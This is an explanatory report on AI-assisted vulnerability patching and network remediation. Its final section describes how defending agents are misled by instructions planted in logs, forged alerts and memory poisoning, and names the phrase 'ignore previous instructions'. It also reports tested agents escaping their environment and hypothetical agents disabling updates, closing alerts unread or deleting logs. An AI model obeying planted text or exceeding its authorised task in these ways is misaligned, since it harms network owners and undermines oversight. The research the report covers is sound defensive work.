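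More checks seem to help. The contest systems with better acceptance rates tested their patches against several exploits, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticise the change. Artiphishell fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and the judges accepted all 11 of its patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to strict filtering and partly to the flaws it happened to patch. At the parcel company, a few minutes of fuzzing would probably have tested a 32-character name.

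Current models are much better programmers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and would presumably write fewer wrong patches. No one seems to have published the same kind of manual review of a 2026 model's patches, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

### How Google checks CodeMender's patches

Google's patch-writing agent, CodeMender, runs many of these checks before a person sees the patch. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes how it uses a debugger and a code browser to look for a bug's cause. In one case, the crash report pointed to a buffer overflow, but the underlying mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. Adding a length check at the point of the crash would have left that mistake in place.

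CodeMender then tests its change by fuzzing the program and by running the old and new versions on the same inputs to compare their behaviour. It also uses solvers, programs that work out whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions, such as "the length passes the check and is still too large". A separate language model checks the differences between the two versions for unintended effects. If it finds any, CodeMender revises the patch.

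The agent can also make whole classes of flaw harder to exploit. Google had it add annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library with a buffer overflow that attackers had used to break into iPhones. The annotations specify how much memory each piece of data occupies, so the compiler can insert length checks. Popa and Flynn write that these checks would have made that overflow unexploitable, along with most others in the annotated code.

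In the six months to October 2025, Google's AI security agent, CodeMender, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* still gave that figure in July 2026, so the public count is out of date. That month, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that has fuzzed open-source projects since 2016. CodeMender now tries to patch memory flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds in enrolled C and C++ projects. Each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's tests in an isolated environment (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). Google sends no patches to projects that prohibit AI-written code.

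Google also offers businesses a preview version to use on their own code. According to Google Cloud's *Now in preview*, this version first builds an exploit and runs it in a sandbox that the customer controls, which removes many false alarms. It then writes and tests a patch.

People still review the patches. In 2025, Google's researchers read every patch before submitting it. Google's engineers do the same for the OSS-Fuzz patches, although Kilian and Ingram call this a temporary measure for the trial phase. In the business version, a developer must approve each change before it enters the code. Google's announcements do not give the share of patches that reviewers reject, which a defender would most want to know before removing human review.

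### What a machine-checked proof adds

A test checks particular inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every input that meets stated conditions. The parcel company's function, for example, has a memory space with positions 0 to 31 and writes to every position from 0 to the length of the name, so it is safe exactly when the length is at most 31.

The correct patch lets the function continue only if the length is below 32, so no input can make it write outside the space. The faulty patch rejects only names longer than 32 characters, so it accepts a name of exactly 32. The function then writes to position 32, which is outside the space, so any attempt to prove this version safe will fail.

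Proofs about real programs are far longer, and experts used to need years to write them. Language models have greatly reduced this work. A model can make mistakes in a proof without doing harm, and nobody has to trust it or read its work, because a small separate program, the proof checker, tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again.

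Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the biggest example so far. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs apply to the compiled program, so they also cover mistakes that a compiler might introduce. Keles reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that Claude wrote about a billion lines in the proof language Rocq for the project, far more than any person could check.

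EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the guarantee. The proofs cover 239 entry points, small test programs that call parts of a library. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Code that none of these entry points reaches could still contain a flaw.

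The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor family much less common than x86, which most servers use. Extending the method to x86 is difficult because its instructions are harder to model, but work has begun. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers one x86 program running under Linux from start to finish.

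The bigger limit is choosing what to prove. The version of the label function that cuts names to 31 characters would pass a no-crash proof, even though it prints incomplete labels. So would a program that never checks who is calling it, like the Splunk function in the KEV catalogue, because it can let a stranger in without crashing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the hard part is writing the specification, the precise statement of what a program should do. They work for a company that sells verification, but the label function supports their argument. Someone at the parcel company has to decide whether a 40-character name should produce an error, a shorter name or a bigger label before an agent can prove that the patch does the right thing.

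For memory flaws, where the desired property is clear, a proof could replace much of the testing, but each patch would need a new proof because it changes the program. For flaws in permissions or business rules, a person who knows the program will probably have to write or approve the specification for some time yet.

### More findings than fixes

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to look for flaws in important software. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Each flaw Anthropic reports to the maintainers becomes a known flaw that needs a new patch.

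Patching soon fell behind the discovery of flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. The company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The number patched was low partly because most reports were recent and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public.

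The gap has since widened. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger that lists individual findings, and the security-data company VulnCheck has compared them:

| Measure | September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in open-source software | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
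| Share of reviewed findings that were valid | 91.4% | 94.2% |

In September, VulnCheck's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) criticised the project, citing the 202 fixes and the mismatch between the dashboard and the ledger. It also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same findings that way. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) added that the ledger showed only 15 more fixes in two months and more than 1,650 duplicates.

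The German journalist and developer Patrick Cornelißen checked these claims against the dashboard in *Glasswing* (2026). He explains that the 629 patches include every finding for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck used the smaller ledger figure, which makes the project look worse. By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed 208 more flaws between the two dates, not 15. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

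But even by the more favourable count, fixes are far behind the nearly 12,000 new findings over the same period. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 findings to maintainers by November, about 13% of the total, and it says human review limits the pace. The 94.2% covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, and it counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix. Garrity's point about severity also stands. An inflated rating takes up maintainers' time, since they will look at a "critical" report before other work.

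Reports that no person has reviewed seem to be much less reliable. Anthropic sends these to projects that ask for them. It had sent 1,129 by May and, according to Cornelißen, nearly 5,000 by 8 October, when it opened its scanner to projects that sign up. VulnCheck reports that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 published reports from this scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess the other nine. Curl is unusually well examined, so other projects may see a higher share of real flaws.

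Sending a finished patch with each report would save maintainers some work, but they would still have to review it. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches have taken up more of open-source projects' time than they saved. Volunteers do much of this work. Gascón (2026) describes in *Newsletter #017* how the OpenJS Foundation, which handles vulnerability reports for many JavaScript projects, stopped all security work for almost three weeks in September and October to give people a rest. It still published a record 34 CVEs in September.

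Organisations that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans a company's code and proposes patches. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these companies fixing their own software rather than having to go through volunteers. By June, many Glasswing partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

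Checking flaws carefully before reporting them may also help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, in which each finding gets a second check and comes with a demonstration. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. He reported that figure himself and it covers only 15 projects, so it may not hold at Anthropic's scale.

An armed force with developers who know its in-house software could work at about Mozilla's pace. If only a contractor or volunteers can change a program, the force would have to wait for them, even if an agent had written a correct patch within an hour.

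## Installing fixes on live machines

A finished patch has to be installed on every vulnerable machine without interrupting the machine's work. Software can copy a patch to thousands of computers in minutes. Most of the delay comes from testing, waiting for a convenient time to restart, and pausing deliberately in case the patch is faulty.

### From the test machine to rollback

At the parcel company, a patch for the office computers and servers goes through six steps:

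| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility test | A spare machine gets the patch and runs ordinary tasks, such as tracking a test parcel | Software runs the tests, but people choose them and judge odd results |
| Maintenance window | The company picks a time when a short outage does little harm | People |
| Staged release | A few machines get the patch before the rest | Deployment software, on a schedule that people set |
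| Restart | The machine loads the new code | Software, often with a person watching important servers |
| Verification | A check confirms that the new version is running, the service works and the old exploit fails | Software, with people investigating failures |
| Rollback | If something breaks, the machine returns to the earlier version | Software if the machine still starts, otherwise people |

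Most of this automation is ordinary deployment software that follows a schedule without AI. AI agents mainly help with the decisions around it. When Microsoft introduced a Vulnerability Remediation Agent for its device-management service Intune in 2025, the agent ranked flaws and recommended fixes, and an administrator decided whether to apply them. Google's CodeMender stops at an earlier stage, after producing a tested patch that a developer must approve. An agent could also write extra compatibility tests or work out why one laptop in the first group to receive a fix failed.

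Choosing the maintenance window is harder to automate because it depends on facts that may not be in any database, such as a big customer's plan to ship 10,000 parcels on Sunday. Waiting for the window can also cause the longest delay. With one window a month, a patch waits about 15 days on average, longer than the three days CISA allows for the worst flaws.

Rolling back an update brings the flaw back, so the owner needs another way to protect the machine in the meantime. Rollback can also fail if the update converted a database to a format the old version can't read. Restoring a backup from before the update would then lose any data added since.

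### A staged release across 100,000 machines

Suppose an organisation has 100,000 computers with the same flaw. It patches 1,000 immediately, another 10,000 after 12 hours and the remaining 89,000 after a further 24 hours. If the patch makes computers crash straight away, staff can stop the release with only 1,000 machines down. But if it causes no problems, 89,000 machines have stayed exposed for 36 hours for no benefit.

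Shorter waits reduce the exposure but miss faults that develop slowly. A patch that leaks memory, for example, might run well for 20 hours before the computer crashes:

| Waits between stages | Time until the last machines get the patch | Machines with the patch when an immediate fault appears | Machines with the patch when a 20-hour fault appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 100,000 | 100,000 |
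| 1 hour, then 2 | 3 hours | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 12 hours, then 24 | 36 hours | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 24 hours, then 48 | 72 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The best schedule depends on how active the attackers are. Suppose they break into one in 10,000 unpatched machines each hour, and one patch in 200 has a 20-hour fault. The expected numbers of machines harmed are:

| Waits between stages | Break-ins | Crashes | Total |
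|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, then 2 | 28 | 500 | 528 |
| 12 hours, then 24 | 332 | 55 | 387 |
| 24 hours, then 48 | 665 | 5 | 670 |

With these numbers, the 36-hour schedule does the least harm. The calculation treats a crash and a break-in as equally bad, but a break-in usually does more damage, which favours shorter waits. If attacks were ten times as frequent, the 36-hour schedule would lead to about 3,400 break-ins and crashes, compared with fewer than 800 for the three-hour schedule. If nobody was attacking, the slowest schedule would be best. A sensible system would therefore start slowly and speed up when it receives reports of attacks, and software could make that change without waiting for a person.

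The first stage also has to cover the different kinds of machine in use. A fault that affects one computer in 2,000, perhaps those with a certain printer driver, has only a 39% chance of appearing among 1,000 computers chosen at random. Many organisations start with the IT department's laptops because IT staff report problems well, but those laptops may have little in common with a warehouse scanner or a payroll server.

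### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike's endpoint monitoring software, Falcon, runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company updates Falcon with new versions of the program and with files of detection rules, which it can send out quickly. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these rule files caused a worldwide outage on 19 July 2024.

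The file contained two new rules for detecting attackers who misuse named pipes, a way for Windows programs to exchange data. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 values to compare, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules and tests had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so Falcon never looked for the missing value and the mismatch went unnoticed. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

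CrowdStrike checked the file before sending it. A program called the Content Validator compared the rules with their definition and passed them, because the definition also used the wrong number, 21. Running the file on one real computer would probably have exposed the problem almost at once, since computers crashed the next time Windows reported this kind of activity. CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of rule, but with a different example, and it did not release these files in stages.

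TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems went into a restart loop. Sending the file to 1% of those systems first would have limited the crash to roughly 80,000.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did little to help computers that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, to catch malware that tries to start first. Many computers therefore loaded the bad file and crashed again before they could download the corrected one. Technicians often had to start each computer in safe mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

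CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made Falcon check the length of its list before reading from it. The company now tests every new rule and releases it in stages, monitoring each group of machines before moving to the next. It can also roll a rule back, and customers can choose where and when to accept new rules. It hired two outside security firms to review the code.

These changes address the causes well, but a rollback command cannot reach a computer that crashes before it connects to the network. A safer design would keep the last working rules on disk and restore them automatically after, say, two failed starts.

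### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. Both flaws could let outsiders run code on a web server without logging in.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of one PHP flaw in 2024. If a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody then knew how to exploit this. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking third-party extensions, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. Work stalled repeatedly until 11 August 2026, when OpenAI and the security firm Calif separately reported that attackers could use the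 flaw to run code.

The developers planned to release the patches on 22 October, but the CVE numbers began to circulate online on the afternoon of the 20th. Attackers now knew that a serious flaw existed, and website owners had no patch to install, so the developers brought the release forward by a day.

Some owners switched off their sites to avoid the risk. Several governments did so before the patch was out, and Nintendo and other companies also took services offline, as Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). The foundation had finished its emergency maintenance by 00:30 UTC on 22 October, according to EconoTimes'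 *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026).

Most attempts to exploit PHP2Shell seem to have failed. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and says that mass activity began soon after the patches came out. The security firm watchTowr told Greig on 21 October that it had seen many attempts, some with AI-written tools, but no successes. By 30 October, website owners had largely averted mass hacking, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*.

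Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The small number of break-ins cannot settle this, because the shutdowns and fast patching may have prevented others. A better clue is how long a break-in took. Deniz (2026), a developer who had to patch more than 300 websites, reports in *php2shell* that a researcher needed about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server set up as a challenge, with $2,000 in Bitcoin as bait. A site that stayed online but was patched within a few hours was therefore probably safe from attackers without a head start. On the 36-hour schedule above, 89% of machines would still have been vulnerable when the researcher got in. But owners could not have known on 21 October how long a break-in would take, and anyone who had been preparing since the 17th would have needed less time. Closing a site for an afternoon was a reasonable precaution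 if it held sensitive data, but less so if it held only public information, such as a restaurant menu.

Preparation also helped organisations respond to the emergency. Deniz's team secured all its websites in 24 hours because it already had a list of which servers ran which PHP version, and scripts to upgrade them. The patch was quick to install because PHP restarts in seconds, and an administrator can usually restore the old version. It still needed testing because it changed memory management and error handling, which almost every web request uses.

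Websites running old versions of PHP were harder to fix. A researcher at the security firm Detectify told Greig that about half of PHP websites run versions older than 8.2, the oldest to receive a full update. For 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, the developers published only small source-code fixes, which someone had to build into a working program, and many sites on these old versions have nobody to maintain them.

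Patching promptly did not rule out an earlier break-in. As Heaton (2026) explains in *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today*, Amazon advised owners to look for signs of one from 17 October onward, since an attacker could have got in before the patch existed.

### Blocking rules, changed settings and live patching

An owner who cannot patch yet can try to block the exploit before it reaches the flaw. A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website and blocks those that match a rule. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, switched on such rules for PHP2Shell at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, before the patch was out (Krebs on Security, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, 2026). The rules also inspected the server's responses so they could stop stolen data on its way out (Cloudflare, 2026).

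This is already a form of remediation without review by the website's owner. Cloudflare turned the rules on by default, and the owner did not have to restart anything. The developers of the website software WordPress warned Cloudflare about another pair of flaws before the announcement so that it could prepare rules. Molteni, Choi and colleagues point out in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities* that the rules protect only traffic that passes through Cloudflare. If a server also accepts direct connections, an attacker who finds its address can bypass the firewall.

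An attacker may also be able to rewrite the exploit so that no rule matches it. Cloudflare invited researchers to try this with its PHP rules, and Deniz reports that one researcher got through. A blocking rule can stop legitimate customers, so it needs testing and a staged release when time allows. It is best used to cover the hours or days until the patch is in place.

Changing a setting can disable the vulnerable feature. On 23 October, PHP's developers warned of a third flaw, which affected only sites with an unusual configuration. They recommended switching off a function that tracks the progress of file uploads and then restarting PHP. Most sites could presumably do without that function. Sites had to rely on the setting for some time, because the developers were still preparing the patch on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

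Live patching installs the real fix without a restart. The patching software loads a corrected copy of the faulty function into memory and redirects the running program to it. Linux and some versions of Windows can do this for parts of the operating system. Live patching works well for small changes, such as the length check in the label-printing function. It is much harder to use when a patch changes how a program arranges its data in memory, because the existing data is still in the old arrangement. The owner also has to update the copy on the disk, or the flaw will return at the next restart.

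Live patching removes the wait for a maintenance window, but patches still need testing because a faulty live patch can crash a computer just as a normal one can.

### Replaying the attack on a copy of the network

A digital twin is a working copy of a network on which staff or software can try a change before making it on the real one. The network's owner can attack the copy, make the change and run the same attack again. If the attack now fails and the copy still runs normally, the owner has direct evidence that the change works. CrowdStrike's validator could not provide such evidence because it only compared a file with a definition.

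In *COHORT*, published in June 2026, researchers at Ben-Gurion University, Fujitsu and a Jerusalem college had AI agents do this. Their system changes settings and permissions, so it produces temporary substitutes and extra protection, not patches. The copies ran real firmware for the firewalls and routers. Each attempt had five steps:

1. A program runs a scripted attack on the copy and records which stages succeed.
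2. One agent reads the record and suggests a change.
3. A second agent turns the suggestion into commands for a computer or network device.
4. A third agent reviews the commands and can send them back, for up to five rounds.
5. The program repeats the attack, then checks that the compromised machine can still reach another internal machine and a website.

A change counted as a success if fewer stages of the attack worked and both connections survived. The researchers tried 12 combinations of network and attack, with ransomware and data theft among the attacks. All the agents used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the cost of each working change:

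| Design | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per working change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent doing everything | 10.7% | $0.09 | $0.84 |
| Separate agents, no revision | 38.6% | $0.22 | $0.57 |
| Separate agents with revision | 46.7% | $0.47 | $1.01 |

A failed attempt on a copy harms nobody, so an organisation could try again. The researchers emphasise the rise from 10.7% to 46.7%, but the version without revision found working changes most cheaply. The full system took about two minutes per attempt and succeeded at least once in 98% of its runs of up to ten attempts.

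Restricting programs and permissions on individual computers worked in 63% to 82% of attempts, depending on the category, but traffic-filtering rules on network devices worked in only 5.8%. Those rules usually looked correct, but the agents had put them on a device that the attack did not pass through, or below another rule that already allowed the traffic. The reviewing agent could not detect these mistakes from the text of the commands, which is the best argument for replaying the attack.

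The test for side effects was much weaker. Many of the successful changes stopped users from running common tools such as curl, which downloads files. At the parcel company, such a change could break a nightly script that fetches customs forms, but both connection checks would still pass. A useful twin would have to run the company's normal work, including month-end tasks.

The definition of success was also generous, since blocking one stage of an attack may not stop the attacker from reaching the goal. Combining several changes lowered the share of attack stages that succeeded by about 52 percentage points, and further changes added little. The attacker followed a fixed script and never looked for a way around the new defence. The researchers tested only Linux computers and did not compare the agents with human engineers. They expect engineers to review each change before using it on a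 real network.

Someone also has to build the copy and keep it up to date, still largely by hand. If an administrator changes a firewall on the real network but not in the copy, a fix can pass every test and then fail when installed.

### Why industrial equipment is harder to patch

Factories and power stations use controllers, small computers that open valves, run motors and read sensors. Restarting a controller can be more disruptive than restarting an office laptop, which takes a few minutes, because it may mean stopping a production line. In some processes, an unplanned stop can damage equipment or injure people. Some plants shut down for maintenance only once a year, so a patch released at a random time waits an average of six months for the next shutdown.

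These machines also stay in service for decades, so expired support and slow manufacturer certification are common problems. A plant may have no spare controller to test on. A delay too small to notice on a web server can also matter when a controller has to react within milliseconds.

Staged release also works less well in industrial plants. A company with 100,000 laptops can risk 1,000 of them, but a plant may have only two controllers of a given type, both essential. Rollback restores the software but cannot undo a physical event, such as molten metal hardening in a furnace during the outage. A digital twin therefore has to simulate the furnace as well as the computers. COHORT leaves open whether its results would carry over to industrial systems.

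For these reasons, owners often leave the controller unpatched until the next shutdown and protect the network around it. They separate it from office computers and allow only a few machines to send it commands. AI agents could struggle with this work. The COHORT agents succeeded in only 5.8% of their attempts to filter traffic and 16% of their attempts to separate parts of a network. They did well at making changes on the computers themselves, but those are the changes a plant owner is least able to allow.

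## How a defending agent can be misled or do damage

An agent that can isolate computers and install patches across a network can also cut off the wrong computers or break every machine it updates. There are three ways this can happen:

- Honest error: the evidence is genuine, but the agent misreads it or picks the wrong action.
- Deception: an attacker controls some of what the agent reads and uses it to steer the agent.
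- Action outside the task: the agent pursues the goal it was given by doing something its owner never authorised.

All three can cause the same outage, but they need different remedies. A better model makes fewer mistakes of its own, but a forged log entry may still mislead it.

### Honest errors

When nobody is deceiving the agent, its most common error is a false positive. An agent can also recognise a real attack but act on the wrong target. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 54 alerts from three scripted attacks, and it proposed 41 responses. For password guessing, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. When an attacker ran malicious commands, it correctly proposed stopping a process but took the process's identifier from the wrong part of the alert.

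In the third attack, the attacker used a stolen account. The model proposed four times to block the attacker's address, but never to disable the account. Blocking the address would achieve little, because someone with a working password can log in from another address.

Some models also treat a log as a list of jobs to do. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) asked eight models to investigate faults in cloud systems and intercepted every command they tried to run. Ten of the test records were harmless, including reports of old incidents that listed the repairs already made. With these records, Llama 3.3 70B tried to run a dangerous command in 44% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%, and the other six models in 4% or fewer. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns, so a few may have been reasonable. But repeating an old repair can easily break a server that no longer has the fault.

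### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A language model receives its instructions and its evidence as a single text. Attackers write much of that evidence, since a web server's log includes the address each visitor requested and the username each visitor tried. Emails and support tickets also contain text from outsiders. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker adds a sentence addressed to the model, and the model may act on it. At the parcel company, the request that carried the exploit could also have included a note saying that the security team had approved the request, and the server would have logged the note along with the exploit.

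Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often this works against GPT-4o-mini. They added four styles of hidden text to artificial log entries that recorded attacks, with 120 malicious entries in each test. The attack succeeded if the model called the entry harmless, left the attack out of a summary or advised doing nothing. The strongest protection overall marked each log field as untrusted data and limited the model to a few fixed answers:

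| Task | Average success, no protection | Average success, strongest protection | Best style, no protection | Best style, strongest protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 21% | 12% | 68% | 33% |
| Summarise the incident | 38% | 16% | 96% | 38% |
| Advise on remediation | 21% | 8% | 39% | 20% |

Across all tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% to 11.8%. But that average includes styles a competent attacker would not use because they almost never worked, such as a blunt order to ignore previous instructions. Forged notes from security staff worked best on labelling, and text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict worked best on summaries. For labelling, marking the fields as untrusted without limiting the answers gave better protection, holding the most effective style to a 17% success rate.

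The consequences are worse when the model can run commands. Shah planted 32 malicious commands in realistic cloud records, often presented as the official repair for the fault, and tested each five times per model. Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o in just over half, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Telling the models to report their findings without fixing anything cut Llama's rate to 30% and left every other model's below 2%. That instruction suits an agent that only investigates, but it rules out remediation.

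Noticing the planted text did not always prevent harm. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged it in 80% of trials, but tried to run a dangerous command, either planted or its own, in 15.6%. In one case, Gemini removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and ran the rest. The newest models probably resist planted text better, but results varied so widely among models tested in the same week that a buyer would have to test the exact model in the product.

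Filters that screen text before the model reads it have had mixed results. In Shah's test, Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 planted commands and Google's caught none, although both caught the same text when it appeared without the surrounding log. Koutidis and colleagues did much better by using a language model as the filter. It raised detection of hidden instructions from 25.0% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. They told the filter to distinguish a log that describes an attack from one that contains instructions, which may explain much of the improvement. Their test was probably also easier, because the hidden text came from public collections of harmful requests meant to trick chatbots, and few of those requests would resemble a believable note from a colleague.

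The filter also increased the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. This delay is tolerable for an investigation that takes a minute anyway, but too long for checking logins. When the filter blocks an entry, the main model never receives it, so a defender should send blocked entries to an analyst. Otherwise, an attacker could hide an intrusion by setting off the filter.

A more basic protection is to record who wrote each piece of evidence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes separating the fields that a cloud provider fills in from those that a visitor can choose, such as file names. Software then links events using only the provider's fields, although the prototype only partly follows this separation. An agent that keeps notes between incidents needs the same protection for those notes. Lazer and colleagues list "memory poisoning" among the main risks of such agents, since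 one false note can affect many later decisions.

### False evidence that provokes a shutdown

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. If forged traffic makes the payroll server appear to be attacking other machines, a defender that responds automatically may isolate the server, giving the attacker an outage without a break-in. The student who got Microsoft's Defender to disable every account on a small test network showed that ordinary containment software has this weakness too.

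Careful reasoning does not help much if the agent assumes that nobody is forging alerts. In the earlier example from the parcel company, a second alert raised the probability of an intrusion from 20% to 92%, above the 84% threshold for isolating the server. That calculation assumed that harmless activity produces such an alert only 2% of the time. Suppose attackers who have not got in can forge it, so that it appears in 30% of the cases without an intrusion. The probability is then:

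0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

At 43%, the agent should examine the server before isolating it. But nobody knows the true rate of forgery, and it can jump from almost nothing to 100% on the day an attacker tries forgery.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which crafted requests put misleading entries into the records that IT-operations agents read. The agents then compromised the systems they were running. Cleaning the records according to their expected structure blocked these attacks without harming the agents' normal work. This should work best where records have a strict format, because a field that accepts only numbers can't hold misleading text.

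Another defence is to compare sources that an attacker would have to forge separately. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing the events a machine sent with those the analysis system received, and checking whether most reports of trouble come from one source. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a defender in which a second policy challenges the first before it acts, to reduce needless countermeasures. The defender's security guarantees assume that at least one source of evidence stays trustworthy. An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can alter most of what that machine reports, so the trustworthy source has to be outside the machine, such as a network sensor.

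A defender can also limit the damage from a successful deception. The system that Koutidis and colleagues built caps the number of actions in each cycle and waits before repeating an action on the same target. A cap of five isolated machines an hour would stop a forger from shutting down a whole company. It would also slow the response to real ransomware on 50 machines, so the software should alert a person as soon as it reaches the cap.

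### Actions outside the task

An agent can also cause harm when nobody has deceived it and it has read the evidence correctly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand helped to write, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might disable security updates because they require restarts, which would meet its goal but leave the system easier to attack. Similarly, an agent judged by the number of open alerts could close them without reading them.

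In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had left the test environment and reached the systems of outside organisations. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) concluded that organisations should not assume agents will always behave as intended. It recommended giving agents minimum permissions, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and increasing autonomy only as confidence grows. It also noted that the test it had examined ran without the usual safeguards. It still expected agents to be a major help to defenders.

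In October, CISA, the National Security Agency and a US Commerce Department centre cautioned AI developers against relying only on AI to monitor other AI (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). They also called for stronger technical barriers, outside auditors and rules for shutting a test down. The advice is voluntary and concerns test environments, but a security operations centre faces the same temptation to rely on AI monitors alone. The head of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read.

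The US Army wants agents to defend its networks, but Army product manager Wayne Sok called one of the incidents a "reality check" and said that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*.

### Privileges, credentials and independent checks

A remediation agent needs more privileges than almost any other program on a network. It has to replace protected files to install a patch, and it may have to stop programs or lock accounts, including an administrator's, to contain an intruder. Because it needs these privileges on every machine it defends, anyone who takes control of it can use it to access the whole network. Activity under the agent's name will also look routine in the logs.

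The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a patching agent with permission to write to any file on company devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, destroying evidence, although the insider has no right to delete them. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A better model might refuse the request, but removing the agent's write access to the logs would prevent the deletion even if the model tried to comply.

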